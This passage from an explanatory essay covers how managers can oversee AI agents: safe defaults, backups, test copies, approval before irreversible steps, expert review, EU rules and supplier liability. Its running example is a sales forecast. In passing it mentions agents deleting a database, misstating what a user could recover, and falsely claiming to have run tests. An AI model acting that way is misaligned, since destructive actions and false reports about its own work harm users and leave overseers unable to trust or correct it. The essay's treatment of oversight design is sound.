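Safe defaults and limits can protect the manager from mistakes that she never notices. Her average loss from a forecast is

p × (1 − d) × L

where p, d and L are the chance of error, her detection rate and the loss from a missed error, as before. With a 20% chance of error, a 17% detection rate and a loss of $5,000, the average is $830. Raising her detection rate to 57% would reduce it to $430. Suppose she could instead order televisions month by month, so that a bad forecast cost only $2,000 before the sales figures exposed it. Her average loss would then be $332 even if she were no better at finding errors. The cost is that she might lose a discount for ordering the whole quarter's stock at once.

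Making new apps private by default works similarly. Strangers could open the apps that Red Access found. In a private app, a missing password check may go unnoticed for years without anyone exploiting it. Sharing an app then takes an extra step. The protection also ends when the owner publishes the app, and a non-expert may publish it without knowing that the check is missing.

Undo and backups reduce the harm from errors that people discover in time. If an agent corrupts a customer list on Monday and the manager notices on Friday, she can restore Sunday's version, but she loses or has to re-enter the valid changes made since. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and she notices after 60, every backup contains the error. Backups also can't unsend an email or reverse the disclosure of a customer's address. The agent must not be able to delete the backups, and the manager needs to know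 how to restore them without asking it, because an agent may be wrong about what she can recover, as Jason Lemkin's was.

An agent can work on a test copy, and someone then moves the result to the live system. If the agent deletes the database, only the copy is lost. This protects well against dramatic accidents, but a wrong formula will still reach the live system unless someone notices it. Setting up a copy takes time and often some technical skill, and a copy of customer data needs as much protection as the original. The agent should also have no password for the live system, in case it confuses the two, as Alexey Grigorev's did.

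Asking for approval only before irreversible steps saves people's attention. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions to prepare and send a sales report. Only emailing the report to customers and deleting the old files can't be reversed, so the manager would see two requests instead of 60. That should help, since Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent should also offer alternatives at these points, such as archiving the old files instead of deleting them, so that people think about the choice instead of just clicking a button.

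Someone still has to decide which steps are irreversible. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as going ahead on sensible assumptions but waiting for the user on consequential decisions, which leaves much of that judgement to the model. A fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, is more predictable, but it will miss cases nobody foresaw and would probably not include forecasts.

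### Passing the work to an expert

Referral, by contrast, raises the chance that someone finds an error, though not the manager's own chance. Suppose a statistician charges $200 to review a forecast and catches 80% of the bad ones, while the manager catches 17%. With the same 20% error rate and $5,000 loss as before, his review saves an extra 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.17) × $5,000, or $630, on average, which is more than his fee. If the agent improves until only 5% of its forecasts are wrong, the review saves about $158 and is no longer worth the fee, unless a bad forecast would lose more money.

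The manager could follow a rule based on stakes, such as having a statistician review any forecast used to set a budget above $50,000. She can apply that rule without judging the work. A rule based on uncertainty is harder to apply, because it depends on how well the agent estimates its own chance of error.

Medical imaging offers some evidence that software can make this decision well. In 2023 Google DeepMind described a system that learned when to accept an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave the decision to a clinician. On past mammograms from Britain, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual process without missing more cancers. But its developers had thousands of scans with known outcomes to train it on, and few offices have such records for their forecasts.

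Experts also have to remain available and alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to oversee it, until nobody in an organisation understands the work well enough to check it. They recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, which takes up some of the time the agent saved. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. An employer could use the results to decide when reviewers need a break or more training, but also to judge their performance. The researchers acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance.

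### Who is responsible

Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a system classed as high-risk must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The maker must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it.

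These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

The Act defines its high-risk category mainly by use, and most office work falls outside it. The category includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's rights or prospects. It does not include a forecast of television sales, however much money depends on it. If the manager used an AI system to rank job applicants, the duties could apply, and her company might have to give the oversight to someone with more relevant skill. Even then, Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules set out what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

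Making suppliers liable for their agents' errors would reduce the burden on the overseer. A supplier sees how its agent fails across thousands of customers and can correct a fault for all of them at once, while each customer sees only her own results and may not recognise a failure. A supplier that had to pay for errors would have a reason to find them and to stop its agent from accepting work it does badly. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory markets, liability protected buyers far better than proof of what the seller had done.

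One objection is that a loss can be far larger than the price of the work. The fund report that GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed was wrong by $25.7 million, and no supplier could cover many such losses from what it charges for the work. It might raise its prices, refuse financial work or add so many caveats that customers stop reading them. Customers might also check less if someone else pays for their mistakes. And the customer often contributes to the error, for example by forgetting to mention that half her shops will close in November.

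Suppliers could instead be liable only for false reports, such as a claim to have run a test that the agent never ran. A log could often show whether a report was false, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a forecasting model was reasonable. But suppliers might respond by having their agents report less.

New EU product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold after 8 December 2026. People do not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so they would not cover a company's losses from a bad forecast. To recover such losses, the manager's company would usually depend on its contract with the supplier.

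### What the agent should tell the manager

A useful disclosure for the sales forecast would be short and specific, and would begin with the gap most likely to change her decision. With invented details, it might read:

- The sales figures run from 5 April to 10 October, so the December forecast does not allow for Christmas.
- When tested on the last seven weeks, the model was wrong by an average of 12% a week. Those weeks contained no major holiday.
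- The forecast assumes that competitors keep their current prices and that your advertising stays at September's level.
- The recommended price of $950 is the best of five between $800 and $1,200. You have never charged less than $900, so the results below that are guesses.
- The returns file would not open, so the forecast counts returned televisions as sold.
- Before setting the December budget, add last year's Christmas sales or ask a statistician to review the model.

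The manager can act on most of this without knowing statistics. She can find last year's figures, correct the assumption about advertising and send a returns file that opens. The 12% also gives her a rough idea of how far wrong an ordinary week could be, which a mean squared error would not. But she has to rely on the agent to mention the returns file, because the other five lines would have looked just as complete without that one.
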